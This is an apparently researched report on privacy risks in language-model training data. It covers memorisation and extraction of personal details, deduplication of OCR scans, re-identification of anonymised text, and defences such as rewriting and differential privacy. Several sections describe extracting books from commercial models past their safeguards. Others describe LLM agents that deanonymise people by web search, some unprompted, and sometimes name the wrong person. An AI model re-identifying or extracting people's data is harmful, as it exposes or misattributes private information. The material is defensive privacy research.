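The researchers inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the modified articles. They repeated some tests with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and a collection of legal text. Each address occurred exactly once in the data, and the researchers checked that the models did not produce it before fine-tuning. They gave each model 25,000 short, random prompts from the web and counted how many of the inserted addresses appeared in the output.

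The model did not reproduce some addresses immediately after training on them, but did so later, after training on other people's addresses. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and in their settings it accounted for up to a third of what the models memorised. The later data usually contained similar names. When the researchers deleted the overlapping text and repeated that part of the training, the model no longer reproduced 167 of 177 such addresses.

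This complicates the advice to put sensitive data early in training. A developer might test a model after its main training, find no personal information that can be extracted, and then fine-tune it on new documents that make old details extractable. The two findings are compatible because the later training in Hubble used ordinary web text, while here it included more addresses like the first ones.

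Borkar and colleagues next trained ten models for three passes each, starting with 10% of the addresses and adding another 10% for each new model. The model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57, and the one trained on all of them leaked 283. Addresses from the first 10% leaked more than seven times as often from the last model as from the first. In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding other people's addresses increased the leakage of those already there.

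The researchers deleted from the training data every address that a model had revealed, retrained it from the same starting point, and repeated the same prompts. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it revealed new ones. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining on unchanged data exposed fewer, so random variation in training doesn't explain the result.

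The newly exposed addresses were already close to the threshold, since the first model had assigned them unusually high probabilities. If Pell asked an insurer to delete her letter and retrain its model, the insurer could comply fully and still expose another claimant. The insurer should therefore test the new model for everyone's details, including those of people who never asked for deletion, but the risk to others is not a good reason to refuse her request.

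These results may not apply to all personal information. An address like firstname.lastname@company can be put together from common parts, so a model trained on many similar addresses may produce a real one partly by combining those parts. This would explain why overlapping names matter so much. A random policy number would be harder to produce this way. Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses, and acknowledge that other types of personal information, such as credit card numbers and postal addresses, could be more or less vulnerable. They also tested extraction, not association, so an address counted as extracted could appear in an unrelated paragraph and reveal nothing else about its owner.

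The addresses could be extracted after appearing only once in the data, which seems to contradict the Hubble results. The likely reason is that one address makes up a much larger share of a small fine-tuning set than one letter does of a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. Fine-tuning also comes at the end of training, when models retain the most.

### Open and deployed models

Most of these tests count only exact matches. This standard is too strict for measuring privacy risk, because a model that gives Pell's address with a comma missing has still revealed it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) presents a method that also covers near matches. Its tests include 10,000 Enron emails and four Pythia models (1 to 12 billion parameters), whose training data is public.

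The choice of emails shows how hard it is to find a realistic test. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which contains multiple copies of the Enron collection, so results on these emails describe repeated text and would probably overstate the risk for a letter that appears once. The comparison emails came from a separate collection that should have been new to the models, but many contained complete news articles that were probably also on the web, and the researchers had to remove those.

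Memorisation is harder to establish in deployed commercial models because outsiders don't know the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) therefore relies on long passages. If a model produces pages of text that match a book almost word for word, memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation, even when the training data is unknown. According to heise online's *Autocomplete*, the researchers extracted large parts of the first Harry Potter novel from models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

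These were well-secured commercial products, so the safeguards companies put around a model do not reliably prevent extraction. But a famous novel is an extreme case of repetition, with many copies and quotations online, so we can infer little from this result about a two-page letter on a history society's website.

The method is also hard to apply to personal details. A model would be unlikely to put a correct nine-digit number next to the right name by chance, but a researcher needs the true record to recognise the match. A common surname or a birth year is almost no evidence of memorisation. A deployed model could therefore leak personal information without any outsider being able to confirm it.

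### Why deduplication may miss repeated scans

If repetition is the main danger, deduplication should be the main protection. It works well on PDFs when the copies are identical. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic websites built from 84.9 million captured PDFs, of which only 15.0 million were distinct. Running OCR on these produced 13.0 million usable texts, and 2.4 million of those were exact copies of others.

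Two scans of the same document rarely give exactly the same text. Pell's letter might be in the insurer's file, the cannery's file and a lawyer's file, with a different stamp on each copy. One scan might have "Coldwell" and another "Co1dwell". With either difference, an exact comparison won't match the copies.

Near-duplicate methods allow for some differences. *FOLD* (2026) explains that they usually break each document into overlapping fragments of three to five words and compare the sets of fragments. One misread word changes every fragment that contains it, so a few errors can greatly reduce the measured similarity.

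Suppose OCR misreads a share *e* of the words in each scan, independently, and the fragments have five words. A fragment is correct in both scans with probability

q = (1 − e)¹⁰.

The scans then share a fraction *q* of their fragments, and the similarity, which is the shared fragments divided by all distinct ones, is

s = q / (2 − q).

With this value as s, the chance that FinePDFs' deduplication software recognises the two scans as duplicates is 1 − (1 − s¹⁰)³².

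| Words misread in each scan | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 99% |
| 2% | 0.69 | 55% |
| 3% | 0.58 | 14% |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.6% |

With three-word fragments, the chance at a 5% error rate would be about 13%. The errors may also be less independent than this assumes, because the same program could misread the same faint word the same way each time, making the scans more similar. Still, an increase in errors from 1% to 3% is small for old paper, and it takes deduplication from nearly always working to usually failing.

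Loosening the threshold would catch more of these scans but also remove documents that merely look alike. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared hashing with a neural network trained to recognise noisy duplicates. It lists OCR errors in older patents as one source of imperfect copies. In one test, hashing flagged 40 times as many pairs as the neural method, including many false positives. A builder who deleted documents flagged this way could lose many different claims that use the same form.

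Some corpus builders keep near-duplicates. Cargnelutti and colleagues used hashing to identify near-identical texts among Harvard's scanned books but left them in the collection because users may want different things from it.

### Do imperfect copies count as repetition?

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, show that a model doesn't treat each scan of the same document as new, so scans that escape deduplication matter. They continued the training of four small models on altered copies of artificial 100-token passages, then used membership tests to calculate how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

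When 10 of the 100 tokens were replaced with plausible alternatives, each altered copy counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. When half the tokens were replaced, each still counted as 0.13 to 0.19. The university's account of the research, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), gives the range for 10% modification as 60 to 80%.

OCR errors usually make less sense than the plausible alternatives in that test. The closest comparison is probably a version in which the researchers replaced tokens at random, where 10 replacements reduced an altered copy's value to 0.54. In other versions, inserting one random token after every 20, somewhat like a stray mark on the page, left a value of 0.83, and shuffling the text so that a tenth of all token pairs were in the wrong order, as might happen when software misreads columns, reduced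 the value to about 0.53.

The researchers also found many imperfect copies in SlimPajama, a web corpus whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. For passages with 1,000 exact copies, they estimated more than 20,000 further copies with up to half the text changed. Deleting every repeated run of 50 tokens, a common, stricter method, would still leave thousands of these altered copies.

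In 2024, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated passages in the Pile also had at least one copy with up to four changed tokens. Earlier studies that counted only exact repetitions therefore underestimated how often models had seen some passages, and may have overstated how well models memorise rare text.

Nobody appears to have measured this on OCR text, so the estimate here is an inference. Suppose six archives have each scanned the same case file, and OCR misreads 5% of the words in each scan. A misread word often breaks into several tokens, so perhaps 10% of the tokens are wrong. Deduplication would probably keep all six scans, and together they might have the effect of three or four exact copies. In the Hubble tests, four copies made membership somewhat detectable, but far from certain.

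The estimate is for the whole file and may not hold for the personal details in it. If OCR reads the policy number as TM-204471 in three scans and as TM-204477 in the other three, the model is trained on both versions and may produce the wrong one. The model is most likely to reproduce correctly the details that OCR reads correctly every time, such as a clearly typed name.

Forms need a separate estimate because their repetition is mostly in the printed text. If a corpus has 10,000 completed copies of an insurer's claim form, a model will probably memorise the questions, but each claimant's answers appear only once. The form might still help an attacker by providing a familiar context for the answers. The results on similar email addresses make this plausible, but no experiment here tests it.

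The evidence is fairly reassuring for a letter that exists in only one scan, at least when a model is pretrained on a corpus as large as FinePDFs. A single copy was barely detectable in the largest Hubble model, even to someone who had the full text. The risk is probably much higher if an insurer fine-tunes a model on its own scanned claims files, because the dataset is small, the documents resemble one another, and they are the last data the model is trained on.

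## Re-identifying people in filtered text

A model has to memorise a letter before it can repeat it, but anyone who opens the corpus can simply read it. If a filter has removed the names, the reader can still compare what remains with a newspaper, a public register or their own memory. Suppose that a filtered claims file contains this invented sentence:

> [NAME], a roofer from Ansterfield, broke his pelvis in a fall in 1978.

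### From a whole country to one roofer

Each detail excludes everyone it doesn't fit. With invented counts, the sentence narrows the population like this:

| What the reader knows | People who fit |
|---|---|
| He lives in the country | 40,000,000 |
| He lives in Ansterfield | 18,000 |
| He is a roofer | 30 |
| He has broken his pelvis | 3 |
| It happened in 1978 | 1 |

The order of the steps doesn't affect the result, but estimating the last counts by multiplying rates is risky. If one townsperson in 1,000 has broken a pelvis, applying that rate to Ansterfield's 30 roofers predicts 0.03 roofers with the injury. The table shows three, because roofers are more likely to break a pelvis in a fall. Treating the job and the injury as independent would make the details look a hundred times more identifying than they are.

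Even if the roofer is the only match, the reader can't learn their name without a second source that connects the fall to a person, such as a local news report or a neighbour who remembers the ambulance.

Business pages often contain enough details to re-identify someone. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues marked an average of about four contextual identifiers and one linkage key per page on the 278 LeakageBench pages that are not advertising forms. They tested each page separately and left inference across pages for future work, so their results don't cover a file that gives a person's town on page 1 and their injury on page 9.

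If a filtered text and another record contain the same number, called a linkage key, someone can match them directly. Some records that allow this are public. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) describes earlier work in which researchers took project numbers from anonymised Swiss court rulings, matched them with a public procurement database, and identified the companies involved.

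### Sweeney's census counts

This way of counting comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who used summaries of the 1990 US census to look for rare combinations of ordinary details in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* page, she found that the combination of five-digit postcode, gender and full date of birth was probably unique for 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. The share was 53% with town instead of postcode, and 18% with county.

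Birth dates do most of the work. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If Ansterfield's 18,000 people were spread evenly over these, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be

(1 − 1/58,400)¹⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 73%.

With only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations, and each would fit about 112 people. The thousands of full birth dates in the tobacco papers therefore make people much easier to identify than the same number of birth years would.

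The 87% may be too high for later years. Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and found 63%. Both figures measure uniqueness, but an attacker also needs a list that links the three details to names. Sweeney had such a list in 1997, when she used the same details to find the health records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, which describes the case, argues that her work is important but not an indictment of de-identification.

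### Inferring what the filter removed

Census tables have a column for each detail, but a reader of ordinary text may have to infer details such as town or occupation. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could make such inferences. They took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes, including location, age, occupation and income. They then gave nine models only the comments. GPT-4, the best model, got 85.5% of the attributes right with its first guess. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

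The researchers next ran the comments through a Microsoft Azure tool and removed every place, person, organisation, date, age and number that it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. It could still infer locations from phrases that a detector of place names would not flag. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

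Anonymising helped most where the writer had stated the attribute outright. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, from 77.9% to 64.2% on those of medium difficulty, and from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The last two percentages match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13, so the drop on the hardest labels may be a single answer.

These were attributes rather than names, and the researchers judged the answers against their own reading of the profiles. They also took the comments from forums chosen as likely to contain personal details. Case files offer some protection that these comments don't, because slang and local knowledge reveal the writer, who in an insurance file is usually a clerk rather than the claimant.

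In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) asked what someone could learn from a filtered record if they already knew a little about the person in it. They split each record into single claims, chose three at random, reworded them, and used a search program to find the record that best matched them. A language model then compared the retrieved record with the original. In a set of medical records, the program found the right record 92% of the time when the records were untouched, and 79% of the time after Azure's tool for removing personal information had processed them. By the researchers' measure, 74% of the original information was still available after processing.

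The 74% compares with 85% for the untouched records on the same scale, so the tool made little difference. The "records" are patient descriptions from American medical exam questions. They typically begin with something like "a 21-year-old man", so a tool for removing names has little to remove. The attacker also started with three true facts from the target record, which is realistic for an employer or a former spouse but much less so for a stranger. Even so, the result was similar for real conversations with a chatbot, where the rate of correct matches fell from 97% to 82%.

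### Swiss rulings that stayed anonymous

Nyffenegger and colleagues gave language models 7,673 rulings that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had published in 2019 with the parties' names removed, and asked the models to name the people. The court, which knew the names, checked the plausible guesses. The models correctly identified only one person, and the two that did so were small models trained on legal text. Most of the other answers were blank, single letters or words copied from the ruling.

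The court's anonymisation was probably better than most filters, because people there make the final decisions, with suggestions from software. The models also could not search the web, so they could succeed only if they had retained news about the case from training. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only the 50 most promising rulings, and it kept answering that the person was not named in the text, perhaps because training had made it reluctant to guess.

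In a second test, the researchers used seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand with the help of newspapers. Without the news reports, the models again identified nobody. The researchers then built a searchable collection of about 100 related articles per ruling and 1,000 unrelated ones, and gave the models the passages that best matched each ruling. GPT-3.5 identified four of the seven people and GPT-4 identified five, though each produced only one full name. Both models missed the two cases that the researchers had found easiest.

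The sample was only seven cases that people had already solved, so it can't be used to estimate a re-identification rate for court rulings in general. The results do suggest that the models failed on the large set mainly because they lacked a second source. GPT-4 produced at least part of the right name for 71% of 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with the names removed. The models had probably seen the original biographies in training, and the test was lenient because it allowed five guesses and accepted a correct first name.

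People can make the same connection without a model. Nyffenegger and colleagues mention that convicts in Switzerland made at least 18 requests to change their names over a decade because people had re-identified them, which they blame on careless media coverage.

### Agents that search for the second source

By 2026, an agent built on a language model could look for the second source itself, searching the web repeatedly until it found a name or stopped without one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed the names, links and handles, and asked the agent to identify the user. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile.

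People who link their accounts are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say their profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. Their results were far lower on a harder test, in which they split each film fan's Reddit activity into two accounts and tried to match the halves. They recovered only 8.5% of users at 90% precision. The share rose from 3.1% for users who mentioned one film in both halves to 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more. By the same logic, a long personnel file should be much riskier than a two-page letter.

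The best evidence on documents where identities are actually confidential comes from 1,250 interviews about people's work, which Anthropic released after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who discussed their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the matches correct but could not confirm them. An earlier attempt by Tianshi Li had identified six out of 24. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish their projects under their own names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

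Wen and Li then built a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit under their own names, and had a model write an invented interview for each, based on the person's web pages but without direct identifiers. The five best of 15 set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. This is higher than the 3.4% for the real interviews largely because everyone in the test had put information about themselves online. Verification may also have missed some true matches among the real interviews.

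The hardest step was finding the right page. Once a person's name appeared in the search results, the agents gave it as their answer 91% of the time, but even the best set-up got the name into the results for only 53% of the interviews. Three open-weight models also identified 15% to 28% of the people using only what they had retained from training. A roofer who fell in 1978 may have left no trace online, which would protect him better than most filters, but he would lose some of that protection if a library digitised the local newspaper.

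*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sometimes link text to a person without being asked. It also repeats a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings from Netflix. In the test with the least information per user, agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for the older statistical method.

### When the agent names the wrong person

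Agents also identify the wrong person. In Wen and Li's test, when the right name was in the search results but the agent gave a different answer, 82% of those answers named another specific person. If that happened with the roofer's file, the agent would attribute his medical history to someone else in Ansterfield.

Such errors become more common if few of the people in a corpus can be found at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the precision of an agent's answers:

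precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the share of people who have a findable profile. The agent names a share T of those people correctly and a share W wrongly. It also names someone for a share F of the people without a profile. Suppose T is 60%, and W and F are both 5%. If everyone has a profile, 92% of the names the agent gives are right. This falls to 55% if one person in ten has a profile, and to 11% if one in 100 does. For old letters, π is probably closer to 1% than to 100%.

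An attacker can reduce these errors by keeping only high-confidence answers. For Wen and Li's six strongest set-ups, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their matching method could find 9% of the findable people at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 were findable. That would require F to be about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match, too few to establish such a low rate.

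### What it costs to hide the details

The simplest defence is to generalise, or replace details with vaguer ones. If the roofer's file is changed to read "a building worker from Ansterfield broke his pelvis in the 1970s", perhaps four people fit the description. Replacing "Ansterfield" with the name of a county of 300,000 people raises that to about 67. But anyone studying falls from roofs can no longer use the record.

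Xin and colleagues measured this loss of usefulness by giving a model the medical exam questions with filtered patient descriptions. Another model rated the text's coherence from 1 to 5.

| Treatment | Right record found | Exam score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 69% | 3.79 |
| Azure's removal tool | 79% | 67% | 3.27 |
| Model removes details, then paraphrases | 70% | 67% | 3.67 |
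| Software generalises the details it detects | 55% | 62% | 2.84 |
| Model guesses attributes and rewrites, three rounds | 54% | 62% | 3.05 |
| New records from a model trained with differential privacy | – | 41–42% | 2.04–2.23 |
| Description deleted | – | 44% | – |

In this study, paraphrasing made the text slightly less useful and generalising somewhat more so. After either one, someone who knew three facts about a patient could still easily find the record in most cases. Differential privacy protected patients far better, but the resulting descriptions were worse than having none. GPT-2 generated those descriptions, and a newer model might do better.

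Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested defences against web-searching agents on 53 of the Anthropic interviews, all of which an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. Their own method, AURA, first uses one model to search the web for the kinds of detail that could expose the speaker. A second model rewrites the interview until it can no longer infer those details. AURA then marks the passages that changed and drafts several replacements for them. It keeps the draft that reveals least, choosing the one that loses the least information if there is a tie, and leaves the rest of the interview unchanged.

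The table's first column of numbers is the range across three attacking models. The second is the share of 4,758 pieces of information about the speakers and their views that a model could still recover.

| Treatment | Re-identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
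| Repeated guessing and rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Word-by-word differential privacy, weak setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
| Word-by-word differential privacy, strict setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The detailed instructions, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, protected fewer people than the brief ones. AURA does better than the older rewriting method on both measures, but it still loses about a quarter of the information and is not guaranteed to protect people against a stronger agent. Readers judged 87% of a sample of rewrites faithful to the original.

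Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones protects people by making the text inaccurate. Wen and Li did this in 143 interviews where at least one agent had identified the person. The agents' average accuracy across 12 set-ups fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, whereas Presidio's masking reduced it only to 62.0%. Some agents detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. Badly scanned text might encourage the same response because it contains many real errors.

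Telling the agents not to identify anyone lowered their accuracy to 21.6%. This helps only if the company running the model enforces the instruction, because someone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

None of these tests used scanned documents or trained a language model on the rewritten text, so it is unknown how much rewriting would reduce a corpus's usefulness for training. AURA would also need more computation than masking with a language model, because it rewrites a whole text several times before it chooses the passages to replace.

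Removing private types of document avoids both the rewriting and the invented facts. Olmo 3's filter did this, removing 4.9% of the documents, but this approach can leave a private record inside a public report, as in the bakery inquiry. Deletion also lowers scores when a task depends on the deleted text, from 69% to 44% in the last row of the exam table.

### The source address

Even a perfectly rewritten letter is easy to trace if the corpus includes the web address of the original scan. Suppose a corpus builder replaces every name in Dorothy Pell's letter and generalises the injury, the cannery and the date, but leaves the link to the history society's scan in the next column. Anyone can open the scan and read her name. If the society called the file "pell-claim-1987.pdf", the link itself reveals her surname.

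According to the column list that Hugging Face publishes, FinePDFs keeps each document's web address beside its text, along with a file path and an offset (a position within a larger file). Its masking of email addresses may stop a model from learning them, but it does little against a person with the dataset, who can use the web address to look up the original while it is online.

The SafeDocs collection keeps the address too. According to Digital Corpora's *CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED Metadata*, the collection's tables also give the name of the Common Crawl archive file that holds each capture and the position where the capture starts. A reader could use these to find the crawler's copy after the website has deleted its own, unless the crawler cut the file short. SafeDocs distributes the complete PDFs for research and software testing, so its users already have the unmasked pages.

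The address is worth keeping because without it, nobody outside the project can check where a text came from, whether the extraction was accurate or whether the publisher had permission to post it. Both SafeDocs and FinePDFs could recover truncated files only because Common Crawl had recorded the addresses. If the history society takes down the cannery papers and asks Hugging Face to do the same, the address is also the quickest way to find the right rows. One document can have several addresses. Digital Corpora lists 8.3 million addresses for 7.9 million distinct files, including one PDF that came from five.

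A builder could keep the web addresses in a private table and publish only a code for each one. The code would have to depend on a secret key, because Common Crawl's index of addresses is public and anyone could otherwise hash every address in it and look for matches. The builder could still find a document when someone asks for its removal, but outside auditors would need permission to see the table. The builder would also have to withhold the file path and offset, because they lead to the same page.

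This arrangement makes most sense for a corpus with thorough masking. In FinePDFs, where the names are still in the text, hiding the addresses would protect very few people and make errors and removals harder to handle. The arrangement also can't stop an agent from finding the original by searching for the letter's wording, if the page is still online and a search engine has indexed it.

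## Mathematical and legal tests of anonymity

Rewriting a letter or hiding its web address makes a person harder to find, but neither sets a limit on what an attacker could learn. Differential privacy sets a limit on how much one record can affect a trained model. Under European law, whether data is anonymous depends on how easily someone could identify the person.

### A limit on the effect of one record

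Suppose an insurer trains a model twice, once with Dorothy Pell's letter in the data and once without it. If the two models behave almost alike, nobody can learn much about the letter from either. Differential privacy makes this idea exact. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

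Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M involves random steps, so the same data can produce different models. Pr is the probability over that randomness. S can be any outcome an attacker cares about, such as "the model completes Pell's policy number". The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can multiply the probability of that outcome. At ε = 0 the factor e^ε is 1 and the record has no effect, while at ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance added to this limit.

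If a model trained without the letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing TM-204471 for some prompt, a model trained with the letter at ε = 2 has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. This bound holds for every prompt, however much the attacker already knows.

Training normally works by computing a gradient for each record, which is the change to the model's parameters that would make it predict that record better. Private training alters this in two ways. It first clips each gradient, scaling it so that no record can push the parameters further than a fixed limit. It then adds random noise. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the update for a batch of B records is

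(1/B) · Σ cᵢgᵢ + (σ/B) · N(0, I),

where gᵢ is the gradient for record i, cᵢ the factor that scales it, σ the noise level and N(0, I) random noise from a bell curve. The noise is large compared with one record's contribution but small compared with a pattern that thousands of records share, so the model can learn grammar without learning Pell's policy number. Each update uses up some privacy, and the developer adds up the losses over the whole run to get the final ε and δ.

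The limit covers only what people can learn from the model. It does nothing for Pell if the corpus itself is public.

### One record is not one person

The definition protects a record, and the developer decides what a record is. Language models usually train on sequences of fixed length, so a sequence is the convenient choice, but one person's information can fill several sequences.

Suppose Lena Orrick's hospital record, in the appendix to the bakery inquiry, is eight pages long. At about 2,500 characters a page and four characters a token, it fills about five sequences of 1,024 tokens. To compare a model trained on all five with a model trained on none, one has to apply the inequality five times, removing one sequence each time. The factors multiply:

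e² × e² × e² × e² × e² = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

Her bound therefore weakens to ε = 10, even though each sequence has ε = 2. The allowance δ grows by a factor of 1 + e² + e⁴ + e⁶ + e⁸, or about 3,400. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance without her record could have a chance of about 2.2% with it. If the chance without her record were one in 1,000, the bound would exceed 100% and so place no limit on the chance with it.

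This is a worst case, and the real effect is probably much smaller. But differential privacy is attractive mainly because its guarantee holds even in the worst case, and for Orrick that guarantee is weak.

### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has 1 billion parameters and was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives its privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2.

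Private training needs very large batches. Google used about 518,000 sequences per update, for 100,000 updates, on 2,048 of its own AI chips. The noise in any direction was typically about 0.61 times the most that one sequence could contribute, so it only partly hid a single contribution. Random sampling adds protection because an attacker doesn't know which batches included a given sequence. If the 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, each had roughly a one-in-25,000 chance of being in any given batch.

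The privacy came at a considerable cost in performance. These are percentage scores on four standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

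In Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare the model's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier, but the model scores well below GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from privacy.

The loss is largest on general knowledge, as expected when a method limits what a model can learn from any one passage. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that privately trained models also state more falsehoods. The study fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, mostly too recent for the model to know. After fine-tuning without privacy protection, 37.5% of the model's claims about those topics were correct. This fell to 33.6%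 at ε = 16 and 31.4% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% before fine-tuning. At ε = 8, the strictest setting, the model had learned nothing measurable about these topics, and it invented claims rather than leaving them out. A model that has not retained Pell's injury might likewise invent one if someone asks about her.

By December 2026, no one appears to have released a language model larger than VaultGemma that was trained privately from the start. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example in September. Sinha (2026) also cited it in a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, as proof that the method works at production scale, but the talk was about fine-tuning.

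### What VaultGemma still repeats

Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorisation, even when it allowed a tenth of the tokens to differ. All the non-private Gemma models it tested had memorised some text.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi point out that most passages in such a sample probably occur only once, and models rarely memorise those anyway. They tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

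These results are consistent with the guarantee, which treats each copy of a passage as a separate record. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three. For a letter included seven times, the bound is ε = 14, or a factor of 1.2 million. Diwan and colleagues could not inspect VaultGemma's training data, so they can't prove that it contained every passage. The comparison still suggests that private training reduced the copying of repeated text by only about 30%.

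They also asked VaultGemma 200 times for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers included details they matched to real people online. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can also produce a common surname and the correct format of an employer's email addresses without having memorised that person's details.

### Text has no natural boundary around a person

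*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that the choice of record affects what differential privacy protects. Differential privacy suits a survey in which each person fills in one row, because removing the row removes everything the survey contains about them. Text has no such rows, and removing a word or sentence seldom removes a secret. Removing everything a person wrote works better, but other people also write about them. In one of the paper's examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie, so deleting all of Alice's messages still leaves Bob's message to Charlie.

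They also reject the idea that widely shared information needs less protection. Differential privacy's bound weakens to kε for a secret that appears in k people's records, so a secret gets less protection as more people share it. But information can be widely shared and still private. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publication, and the contents were still confidential. A guarantee for each secret would solve this, but the developer would first have to find every passage that refers to the secret, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

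Scanned archives fit this argument even better than private messages do, because people like Pell wrote few of the pages about themselves.

Researchers sometimes leave out the difficult documents. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies privacy protection per user to the Enron emails, but excludes received emails, forwarded emails and duplicated threads because text with several authors needs more complex treatment. An archive of case files consists largely of text with several authors.

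Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. They concede that private training protects individuals better than ordinary training, and that the real leakage is often lower than the calculated bound. Sinha and McKenna defend the partial guarantee in similar terms. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, they write, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply facts that occur in many. The claim about single sequences slightly overstates the protection, since ε = 2 still allows a sevenfold increase in probability.

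A partial guarantee does limit memorisation, but it is strongest for a letter that occurs once in a huge corpus, and in the Hubble experiments such a letter left little trace even without the guarantee. Private training probably helps most when a company fine-tunes a model on a small collection of its own files. The company can often choose a better unit to protect in that case, too. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together when it is clear which data belongs to which user. An insurer could do this by treating all the pages with one policy number as a single record. The scans would need accurate OCR, because a misread digit would split one claimant's file into two records.

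### The European test of identifiability

The GDPR's definition of personal data depends on whether a person is identifiable, not on how much a record affects a model. Under Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory introduction, deciding this means considering all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, directly or indirectly, by the organisation holding the data or by anyone else. Relevant factors include cost, time and available technology. If the person is not identifiable by any of these means, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it. Replacing names with codes does not make data anonymous if someone could use additional information to reverse the replacement.

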